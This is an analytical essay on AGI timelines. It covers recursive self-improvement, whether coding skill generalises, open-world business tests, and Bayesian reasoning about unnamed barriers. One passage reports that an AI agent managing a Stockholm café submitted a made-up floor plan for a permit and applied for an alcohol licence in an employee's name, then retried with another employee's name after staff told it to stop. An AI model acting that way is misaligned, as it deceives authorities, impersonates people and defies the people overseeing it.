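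The construction claim has a better defence. Much AI research consists of raising a number, such as the speed at which a small language model trains, and agents already beat human experts at some tasks of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If little of it does, an agent with poor judgement might still get to AGI by trying thousands of changes and keeping those that raise the score. But it would need a score that only AGI could raise, and the published tests of judgement, memory and insight are poor substitutes.

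### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic gave a more favourable picture in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Even if the 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, by Amdahl's law, the whole process would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller if supervision takes a lot of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of Claude's code had already become the bottleneck by June.

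Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* also gives some evidence on Claude's research judgement. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction in 64% of the cases where Anthropic's researchers thought, in hindsight, that they had gone in the wrong direction, but in only 20% of the cases where they thought they had chosen well. Wiblin points out that people are much easier to beat in cases selected for their mistakes, and that an AI judged which direction was better. A 20% rate still makes the model useful as a second opinion, but it is a poor basis for letting the model choose the direction.

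Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements faster. Progress accelerates by itself if

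a + b × c > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing algorithms get 1% better, not counting any help from AI. It is usually well below 1 in established industries, because people find the easy ideas first. *c* is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the capability of AI systems, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capability speeds up new improvements. If *a* were 0.4, *b* × *c* would have to be more than 0.6.

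To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of about 40 benchmarks into one number. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but the condition requires about four times. They describe this as a rough calculation from uncertain data and think the gain per point has been rising, so the condition might be met soon.

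Even then, the result might not be an AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs require. A system could keep getting better at making AI training cheaper without learning to negotiate with suppliers. The feedback could also stop early if people had to supply something the systems lacked, such as research taste, or if computing power ran short. Wiblin reports that one researcher could now do in an afternoon some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago, partly because of shared code. Despite such gains, AI progress stayed at roughly the same pace over that decade because the problems got harder.

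Soares did not rely on AI speeding up its own development. But according to Bensinger's summary in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he thought the endgame would already have begun by the time AI could contribute significantly to AI progress. He thought it might then last three months or three years. If 26% counts as a significant contribution, the next few years will show whether he was right about this.

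### One ability or many

The case for a common ability starts with the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, in which they look for a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between test scores. The quantity common to success on all the tests is called *g*, for general intelligence. If machines had something similar, a high score in programming would be good evidence of ability at other tasks.

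The human result does not necessarily apply to machines. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes Chollet's point that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, and that psychologists validate them by whether they predict things people value, such as success at school. So *g* describes how people differ on human tasks. Roitblat adds that training breaks the usual link between a test and what it predicts. For example, a large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in a child, but a language model's developers determine its vocabulary.

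Researchers can do the same analysis on AI systems, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on others, which is why a single index of 40 benchmarks is useful. A simpler explanation than a general factor is that newer models generally have more parameters, data and computing power, so they do better at almost everything. Height and vocabulary also rise together among children aged 4 to 14, and an analysis that ignored age would find a single factor behind both. To see whether the two are connected, a researcher would compare children of the same age. The equivalent test for AI is whether, among models of similar size and date, those that are better at programming are also better at unrelated work.

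An experiment would be more convincing than correlations. A developer could copy a model, train one copy further on mathematics and code with automatic checking, give the other the same amount of training on ordinary text, and test both at tasks like negotiating a lease or planning a family's summer. If the first copy did clearly better, the training on mathematics and code would have improved something more general. Wiblin considers the size of this spillover one of the main uncertainties about when AGI will come. In July 2026 he knew of no published measurement of it, though he thought the companies might have their own. If the spillover is large, more training on code and proofs might be enough to make AI systems good managers, but if it is small, they could become superhuman programmers and remain mediocre at running a small business.

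The unit-distance result suggests that broad training helps with mathematics, because it came from a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not specialised in mathematics. But premise 3 requires spillover in the other direction, from mathematical skill to other abilities.

Existing systems have very uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the AGI score and none for storing new memories. Kirgis and colleagues mention that language models have not reached the ceiling of SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, though they have reached it on much more technical benchmarks. They also describe an Epoch AI test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could all write down what they had learned after each game, but none had improved after 30 games.

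These results rule out the strongest form of the common-ability claim, that one ability is enough for everything, but they don't rule out a weaker form. AI systems might have a general ability but perform unevenly because of a few specific defects, such as the lack of lasting memory. In that case, good programming would show that a machine had the general ability, but developers would still have to repair the defects, each of which might take months or decades.

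### What a correct answer shows

Roitblat objects, more basically, that inferring general intelligence from success at a task commits the logical fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if every generally intelligent system would pass a test, other systems might pass it too. The philosopher Ned Block made a related argument in 1981, that a machine might hold a conversation without intelligence, for example by looking up stored replies.

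Roitblat uses a chessboard puzzle to contrast two ways of solving a problem. The puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left after two opposite corners are cut off the board. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person may notice that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the missing corners were both red. That leaves 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so the task is impossible. Both methods give the right answer, but the second also settles the question for a board of any even size.

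The logical point is correct, but success can still be evidence of general intelligence. The evidence is stronger when a system is less likely to pass without general intelligence. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, and that a generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a specialised system would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance to only about 14%. If a specialised system would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises it to about 91%.

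Intensive training on tasks that a computer can check is a well-known way to become good at programming or theorem proving without general intelligence, so success at either is weak evidence of it. Success would be better evidence if the task were changed so that the specialised method stopped working, as a much larger board would defeat the search for arrangements. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were an attempt to do this, though doubts remain about how much the models had been trained on similar games.

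Roitblat also predicted that models like those of 2025 would be unable to solve insight problems whose answers nobody knew. A model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture seems to refute him, since nobody knew that the conjecture was false. According to Wiblin, however, the model had no sudden insight, but listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked. Human mathematicians mostly work like this too. By Roitblat's own reasoning, the correct answer doesn't show whether the model needed an insight, so his prediction is hard to test unless he can say how an observer would recognize one.

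### Shops, a café and the AI Village

Timing is easier to investigate, because we can compare what machines do well with what they still do badly. *Open-world evaluations* are tests in realistic, loosely defined situations, often with real money and real people. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* surveys ten of them. Wiblin collected results from several tests, ranging from well-specified tasks to whole businesses.

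| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified pieces of work from 44 professions | Graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files | Fable 5 completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, against more than $60,000 for a good human player, by its makers' estimate |
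| AI Village | Carry out real projects, such as raising money and organising events | $2,000 raised for charity, and 23 people at an event in a park |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real café | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The first two rows show the contrast most clearly. Fable 5 beat experienced professionals at single tasks that were already defined, but rarely completed everything when it had to find out what mattered among thousands of files. AI models graded the first test, and human graders might have been less generous. Less than a year earlier, though, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the improvement is probably real.

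Andon Labs, the company behind the café and the shop, handed almost all the management to AI. The system in Stockholm, called Mona, found electricity and broadband suppliers and managed two baristas through an office messaging program. It also bought 120 eggs, although the café cannot cook eggs, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, which left the café with nothing to sell. It submitted a made-up floor plan when applying for an outdoor seating permit. It also applied for an alcohol licence in an employee's name, and after staff told it to stop, it tried again with another employee's name.

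The losses alone prove little, because most human-run cafés also fail within a few years, and rents in San Francisco are very high. The mistakes are more informative, because a new human manager might well lose money but would be unlikely to order eggs for a café with no stove, or to impersonate a second colleague after being caught impersonating one.

Of the three businesses in the table, only the simulated vending machine has both a trend and a human standard. A year earlier, models ended with about $1,000. Their results have since risen tenfold, and another year at that rate would take them well past $60,000. But some recent models did worse than their predecessors, because training had made them less willing to use ruthless tactics. The best strategy is also rather odd. It involves persuading suppliers to give away stock almost for free, so a model that learned it would do well without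 being much better at business.

Wiblin thinks AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. He adds that nobody can say whether the gap between AI's performance on messy work and on clean work is narrowing or widening, because no measure covers both. The timing claim depends on whether that gap is narrowing. The evidence predates GPT-6 Astra, so it may understate what AI can do now.

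The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that computers will master different tasks at about the same time. In a 1998 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving lay at about the same height in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination were high peaks that he expected the water to cover within another half century. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but computers became good at research-level proofs only in 2026. Since almost thirty years separated two tasks that an expert had considered about equally hard, it is risky to assume that computers will master programming and shopkeeping within months of each other.

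Soares could answer that the remaining failures have a common cause. According to Bensinger's summary in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thinks it possible that everything else will fall very quickly after one or two more key insights. The tests give some support to the idea of a common cause. Models playing the vending game did not try to work out how to make the most money, the AI that ran the San Francisco shop gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, and the research agents never started again with a new approach. If these failures all come from one missing ability, a developer who added it might make AI better at running shops, running cafés and writing research papers at the same time.

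But the failures may look alike because, in each case, the consequences of a decision take a long time to appear and are hard to score, so the training that made models good at code doesn't work well. Developers might then need to collect different data and build different training environments for each type of work. Carlsmith had suggested shortages of such data and environments as a reason to expect automation to be gradual.

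### If the good version has not arrived yet

A defender of premise 3 can accept all this evidence and reply that machines still lack the full version of these skills. No system has yet met the full definition of robust programming, and none has shown that it can choose important mathematical questions. The defender says that a system that could do these things could also run the café.

For programming, this is a reasonable reply if the defender fixes the standard in advance. Otherwise, premise 3 could become true by definition. For example, several companies could employ an AI system as a software engineer for a year, alongside experienced human engineers. Judges would then compare their code on each property of robust programming, without knowing who wrote it. If the AI did as well as the humans on every property, it would count as a good programmer, whatever its other abilities.

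The same system would then take on jobs nobody had specially trained it for, such as keeping a firm's accounts, managing a café and answering an unpublished research question. Suppose the defender allows another year for improvements, which is a generous reading of "a hair's breadth". If the best systems descended from it were still clearly worse than competent people at most of those jobs, the common-ability and timing claims would be false for programming. The construction claim would also be false if the system had ample computing power and spent that year trying to build a better successor, but achieved no more than a human team.

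The reply is weaker for theorem proving in the usual sense of proving given statements, which machines already do well. If they still cannot do most office work at the end of 2027, that ability will not have put them very close to AGI.

The defender could define either skill more broadly. Robust programming already requires many of the abilities on the published lists of what machines lack. The more of these abilities "good programming" includes, the more likely premise 3 is to be true, but the closer it comes to the near-trivial claim that a machine with general abilities is close to AGI.

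If a single change to a model, such as a better way of learning on the job, made its code easier to maintain, its café profitable and its research papers acceptable, that would be good evidence that one missing ability had limited all three. This result would help the defender most, because it would not depend on how the claim is worded.

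## What the lack of a nameable barrier says about when AGI will come

Premise 4 holds that nobody knows of a definite milestone between present systems and AGI, so nobody should be confident that AGI is far off. This could be right even if good programming turns out to be a long way from AGI. The first half is literally false, because continual learning is one such milestone. But most of the other abilities people call missing have no good test, and a forecaster has to decide how much this vagueness should change her estimate.

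People's inability to name a clear barrier to AGI is evidence that AGI is near only if they would be more likely to name one when AGI was far off. If naming one would be just as hard fifty years before AGI as five years before, their inability to do so isn't evidence of when AGI will come.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks that if it will, a careful search for definite barriers has a 90% chance of finding none. She searches and finds none. To update her forecast, she also needs to estimate the chance of finding none if AGI is more than ten years away.

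In 1,000 cases like hers, AGI would be near in 250, and the search would find nothing in 225 of those. AGI would be far off in the other 750. If the search found nothing in 60% of these, that would add 450 cases. AGI would then be near in 225 of the 675 cases without a nameable barrier, or 33%.

| Chance of finding no barrier if AGI is far off | Near, no barrier | Far off, no barrier | Probability that AGI is near |
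|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 675 | 25% |
| 60% | 225 | 450 | 33% |
| 10% | 225 | 75 | 75% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. She starts at 1 to 3 and multiplies by the ratio of the two chances. A ratio of 90 to 60 gives odds of 1 to 2, and a ratio of 90 to 10 gives 3 to 1. Every row uses the same observation, so two people can agree that nobody can name a barrier and still disagree widely about when AGI will come.

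If the forecaster counts continual learning as a definite barrier, her search has succeeded, and the figures in the middle row lower the probability that AGI is near from 25% to about 8%. The drop is this large because those figures assume that people almost always run out of barriers to name well before AGI arrives. But if developers sometimes overcome a barrier within a year or two of somebody naming it, people could go on naming barriers almost until AGI arrives. If a search would find a barrier 50% of the time when AGI is near and 70% of the time when it is far off, finding one lowers the probability only to 19%.

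### How likely is vagueness when AGI is far off?

The main reason to choose a high figure is that developers train their systems on whatever people can specify, so the abilities that remain would tend to be vague at almost any distance from AGI. Carlsmith's point that people must understand a technology before they can list the obstacles to it also favours a high figure.

Driverless cars are an example of a large gap that was hard to name. Many executives and engineers expected fully autonomous cars to have become widespread years ago. Their cars could already drive themselves on ordinary roads but couldn't yet handle an enormous number of rare situations, none of which looked like a barrier on its own. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done". Companies run taxis without drivers,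 but only in chosen areas and with staff who can help remotely.

The forecaster may also count the same evidence twice. People have fewer barriers to name partly because AI has improved so fast. If she considered that progress when she arrived at 25%, her estimate already partly reflects the lack of barriers, and she should change it less than the table suggests.

The best argument for a low figure is that around 2006, when AGI was at least twenty years away, people could easily name image recognition and Go as barriers. Many more people look for weaknesses in AI systems now than in 2006 or 2021, and finding a fundamental one would make some of them well known, so an obvious barrier would be less likely to go unnoticed.

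A related argument relies on measurements. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, writing in a personal capacity in March 2026: "We no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". When the best models could complete only software tasks that took people a few minutes, people could cite that as a reason to expect a long wait. Christiano thought that arrival within one to four years had become consistent with existing trends. This is a better version of premise 4 than Soares's, since it doesn't depend on how well people can describe what is missing. But some of the indicators stopped being informative because the tests were too easy to show how much remains.

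On balance, 60% is more reasonable than 10%. The single historical period is weak evidence, because people in 2006 named barriers that machines later overcame without becoming AGIs, and evidently missed the ones that would last. An update from 25% to about a third makes it unreasonable to confidently dismiss near-term AGI, which is all that premise 4 claims, but it is far too small to make near-term AGI likely.

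### Six months per obstacle

In early 2023, some AI safety researchers took a stronger position than Soares. They said they could think of no obstacle that would last more than six months once companies put effort into it, and they saw a significant chance of AGI within five years. As evidence, they cited game-playing agents, image generators, speech recognition and some progress in robotics. They also claimed that AI was superhuman at just about any task people could define a benchmark for, which was plainly false at the time.

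Critics replied that they could see several obstacles. One was willing to bet that ten authors picked from the leading machine-learning conferences could name more than ten well-defined obstacles between them. Another gave examples of how long much narrower problems had taken large, well-funded teams. DeepMind needed up to two years to reach professional level at Go and three to develop AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI needed two and a half years to reach professional level at a restricted form of the video game *Dota 2*.

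Others thought there were obstacles but were not reassured by them. One person estimated that they would take about three years of research to overcome. Another saw several large obstacles but had no idea how long they would last, because naive reasoning suggested that clever researchers should have solved them by 2020, and somebody might solve them the following week.

The researchers had asked anyone who disagreed to say so without describing the obstacles, apparently because a description might help developers. This request undermines their evidence, because if everybody who knew of a barrier kept quiet, the public would hear of none whether AGI was five years away or fifty, as in the first row of the table. One commenter, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, at first withheld his obstacle but later revealed that it was the models' lack of agency, the ability to pursue goals independently.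 Coding agents overcame much of that obstacle in late 2025, after nearly three years.

Continual learning has also remained an obstacle for far longer than six months, despite a good deal of work. If defenders of the six-month rule explain this by saying that companies have not yet made a serious effort, the rule becomes almost impossible to test, because they could say the same about any obstacle that lasts.

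### Bridges and animals

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) disputes the inference itself. He calls it the "no blockers" intuition, the idea that researchers have removed whatever kept current systems from becoming AGI, so AGI could come at any time. He objects that a bridge holds weight because someone designed it to, not just because nothing prevents it. Likewise, nobody would look for a blocker to explain why most computer programs don't keep gaining new abilities.

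Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that the intuition is roughly right for things that grow. He gave the example of animal breeders, who succeed without understanding genetics, provided nothing gets in the way. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start from genes that evolution has already refined, whereas AI developers have no stock of working minds to select from. He would expect AGI much sooner if developers were modifying simulations of whole human brains.

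Benson-Tilsen discusses two other cases in which people can reasonably assume success. An engineer who has designed many similar devices can expect the next design to work unless she sees a specific problem, because her experience will supply the details, but nobody has experience of building an AGI. People can also rely on a competitive market to find a solution if one is feasible. But this means only that someone may eventually work out what is missing, and he calls it an accounting mistake to treat that future discovery as knowledge we already have.

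Large language models fall somewhere between bridges and animals. Many of their abilities appeared without anyone planning them, which supports Kokotajlo. But Benson-Tilsen thinks that what a model learns comes mostly from its data, so human writing is to a model what genes are to a breeder. If so, growing a model should work well for abilities that people have recorded and badly for the rest. The unit-distance result suggests that models can now go somewhat beyond what people have recorded, at least where they can check their reasoning.

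He also criticises the more specific intuition that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play (improving by competing against oneself). When a paper introduces some form of X, people conclude that the last blocker is gone, but the first working form is usually much weaker than the one they had in mind. A program that plays Go against itself uses self-play, but children's play is far richer. The same caution applies to systems that have some form of memory because they keep notes.

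Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within roughly 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075, but he stressed that he had almost no idea how many new insights it would need. His argument is a good reason to choose a high figure in the third step of the example, since people who have no design for a machine can't be expected to know what they are missing. But it is not a reason to think that AGI is far off, because developers who don't know what is missing might be missing very little.

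### The case for ruling out AGI by 2032

The most confident sceptics think they can name the barriers. An October 2025 estimate put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%. By its standard, an AGI must learn from examples as efficiently as people do and handle new situations as well as they do. The reasoning was that language models could do neither, that suitable training data was running out, and that benchmarks overstated the models' abilities because they included only tasks whose answers a program can grade. On this view, a new type of system would have to replace language models, and seven years was too short to get from a first idea to a working AGI.

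Several of the case's supporting examples were out of date within a year. The best systems scored below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 when the case was made, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of it nine months later. The case also relied on the claim that no language model had produced a new theoretical insight, but one disproved the unit-distance conjecture seven months later. Inefficient learning is still a weakness, so that part of the case has held up better.

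A critic replied that language models had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in 2025. Almost anyone would have called that extremely unlikely beforehand. This is a fair reply to the claim about seven years, but those seven years did not produce AGI, and the last steps to it may be the slowest.

The bigger problem is how confident the forecast is. To get from 25% to 0.1%, the forecaster would need evidence about 333 times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. The lack of certain abilities can't be evidence that strong, because machines have acquired some abilities they lacked within months. Another critic argued that machines may not need to learn as efficiently as people, because they are fast and cheap enough to read every paper in a field, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

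### The record of named barriers

People have named enough barriers for us to see what usually becomes of them.

| Barrier | When people named it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go at professional level | Well before 2006 | Fell by 2016, after up to two years of concentrated work |
| Unfamiliar grid puzzles | 2019 | Fell after about five years |
| Pursuing goals independently | Early 2023 | Largely fell for software after nearly three years |
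| Learning from experience, as a requirement for useful agents | 2025 | Bypassed within months for well-specified programming |
| Original theoretical results | October 2025 | Fell in mathematics after seven months |
| Messy real-world tasks | Early 2025 or before | Still standing, with some progress |
| Continual learning itself | Decades ago | Still standing |

The years between naming a barrier and overcoming it are hard to compare because they can greatly overstate the work involved. Go remained a barrier for decades but was overcome quickly once a strong team used the right methods. The table also favours barriers with clear tests, since nobody can say exactly when a vague one was overcome. Every entry with a clear test has been overcome, and the two that remain are slow or expensive to test properly. We would expect this pattern if entries were selected for how clearly they were specified,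 so past successes are a poor guide to how soon the last two will be overcome.

Barriers that machines bypass matter most for forecasting. Wiblin observed in July 2026 that coding agents became useful without visible progress on two supposed requirements, continual learning and world models (internal representations of how the world works). So a forecaster can correctly identify something machines lack and still make a bad forecast, if machines turn out not to need it.

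Bypassing worked for well-specified programming tasks, but the shop and café described in the previous section suggest that it has not yet worked for running a business. An agent can consult notes about a codebase, but everything a manager learns about her staff may be harder to write down.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* set out in early 2025 what people should expect to see if AGI were only a few years away: major progress on many of its indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Several have since appeared, including much better scores in advanced mathematics, agents that many programmers use, and rapidly growing investment in data centres. But the list also called for at least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably one that made continual learning possible, and for agents that could handle long tasks without clear right answers,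 and these have not appeared. By the paper's own standard, the evidence that AGI is only a few years away is mixed. Even if progress were that fast, the paper described AGI before the end of 2028 as hard to imagine.

### What the long forecasts assume

Forecasters can't wait for a complete list of barriers. The simplest way to allow for the missing ones is to ask many people for their overall judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

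The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast and drop the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

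The experts also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Their median was 2030, 20 years before their median for AGI, and the superforecasters' gap was 19 years. The experts evidently don't think that reliable programming, at least on tasks of that length, is very close to AGI.

Both groups may be too cautious. They expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

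This is a reason to move the long forecasts earlier, but not necessarily by much. Progress over 18 months is easiest to score on well-specified tasks, which is where AI improves fastest. Someone could underestimate AI's progress on every benchmark and still be right that it will take decades to learn to do messy work.

Superforecasters already expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 of them surveyed that year gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 figures imply about 40% by the same date. The two surveys defined AGI differently, however. The 2022 definition required some robotics but no long independent projects or new scientific insights, so a system could have met it without being able to do most remote jobs.

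### Forecasts based on programming

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, tries to measure the gap. It starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This definition neatly avoids having to describe good programming by using a choice the company would make instead.

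In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

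A rough calculation shows how much such judgements affect the forecast. The best 80% horizon at the time was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is between ten and eleven doublings away. At four months each, these would take about three and a half years, until late 2029, so Kokotajlo's earlier date requires the doublings to speed up. At a constant rate, keeping the old requirement of a three-year horizon would add about six months.

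By August the group was dissatisfied with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. The intangible barrier was still in their model, now as an unknown number. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift is currently 2, that an Automated Coder requires 20, and that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which again gives mid-2028.

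Forecasting from uplift doesn't require knowing why AI cannot yet do the rest of the work, but the current uplift is uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a speed-up factor of about 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its estimate too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the predicted milestone by about a year. The full model also requires an assumption about whether AI will automate the last programming tasks gradually, in a long tail, or more or less "all at once". Carlsmith raised the same question about human work in general.

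The AI Futures Project also allows for barriers that nobody has thought of. Its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly to account for unknown causes of delay. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, moving its date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks better. It is sensible to handle unnamed barriers by adding time to the forecast, and the amount can be based on how far earlier forecasts missed.

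### The forecasts of autumn 2026

On 10 November 2026, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It was responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

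Naam draws the opposite conclusion from recent evidence. He points out that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend or the group's original scenario. He thinks forecasters should now rely on records of actual work. The two sides are partly looking at different things, since METR's estimate is about the pace of research at Anthropic and Naam's figures are about single tasks at OpenAI and Google. AI that fails at many short tasks could still speed up research considerably if people can quickly spot and discard the failures, but it would be much harder for that AI to replace all the researchers.

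Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, too, has shortened his forecast. He now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, having said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. He can still name barriers, and in April he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, but he expects researchers to solve them soon. He also sets a high standard for AGI. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the subject seriously.

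| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | How the forecast treats what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Left to each person's judgement |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI with very large effects on the world | Median about 2075 | An unknown number of new ideas |
| Kokotajlo, in April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Longer time horizons |
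| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Faster research with AI's help |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Named problems that he expects researchers to solve |

Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. An Automated Coder could arrive in 2028 and AGI in 2050 if programming ability helps little with other work. The shorter forecasts assume that automated programmers and researchers can quickly build whatever is missing, which would make such a long gap unlikely.

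Forecasts have also changed direction more often than the list of barriers has changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that forecasters generally moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025 and earlier ones again in early 2026. AI systems lacked continual learning throughout this period. Forecasters seem to respond mostly to how impressive the latest systems are, and to give a named barrier little weight until somebody shows that it has stopped progress.

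Wiblin brought his expectations forward by only about a year in response to the events of early 2026. He found it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, but also saw a real chance that this would take until the mid-2030s. One of his reasons is a barrier that can be stated in numbers, the supply of computer chips. By 2030 the AI industry will be using so many of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from other industries. If AGI has not arrived by then, computing power will probably increase more slowly, which may also slow progress on whatever is still missing.
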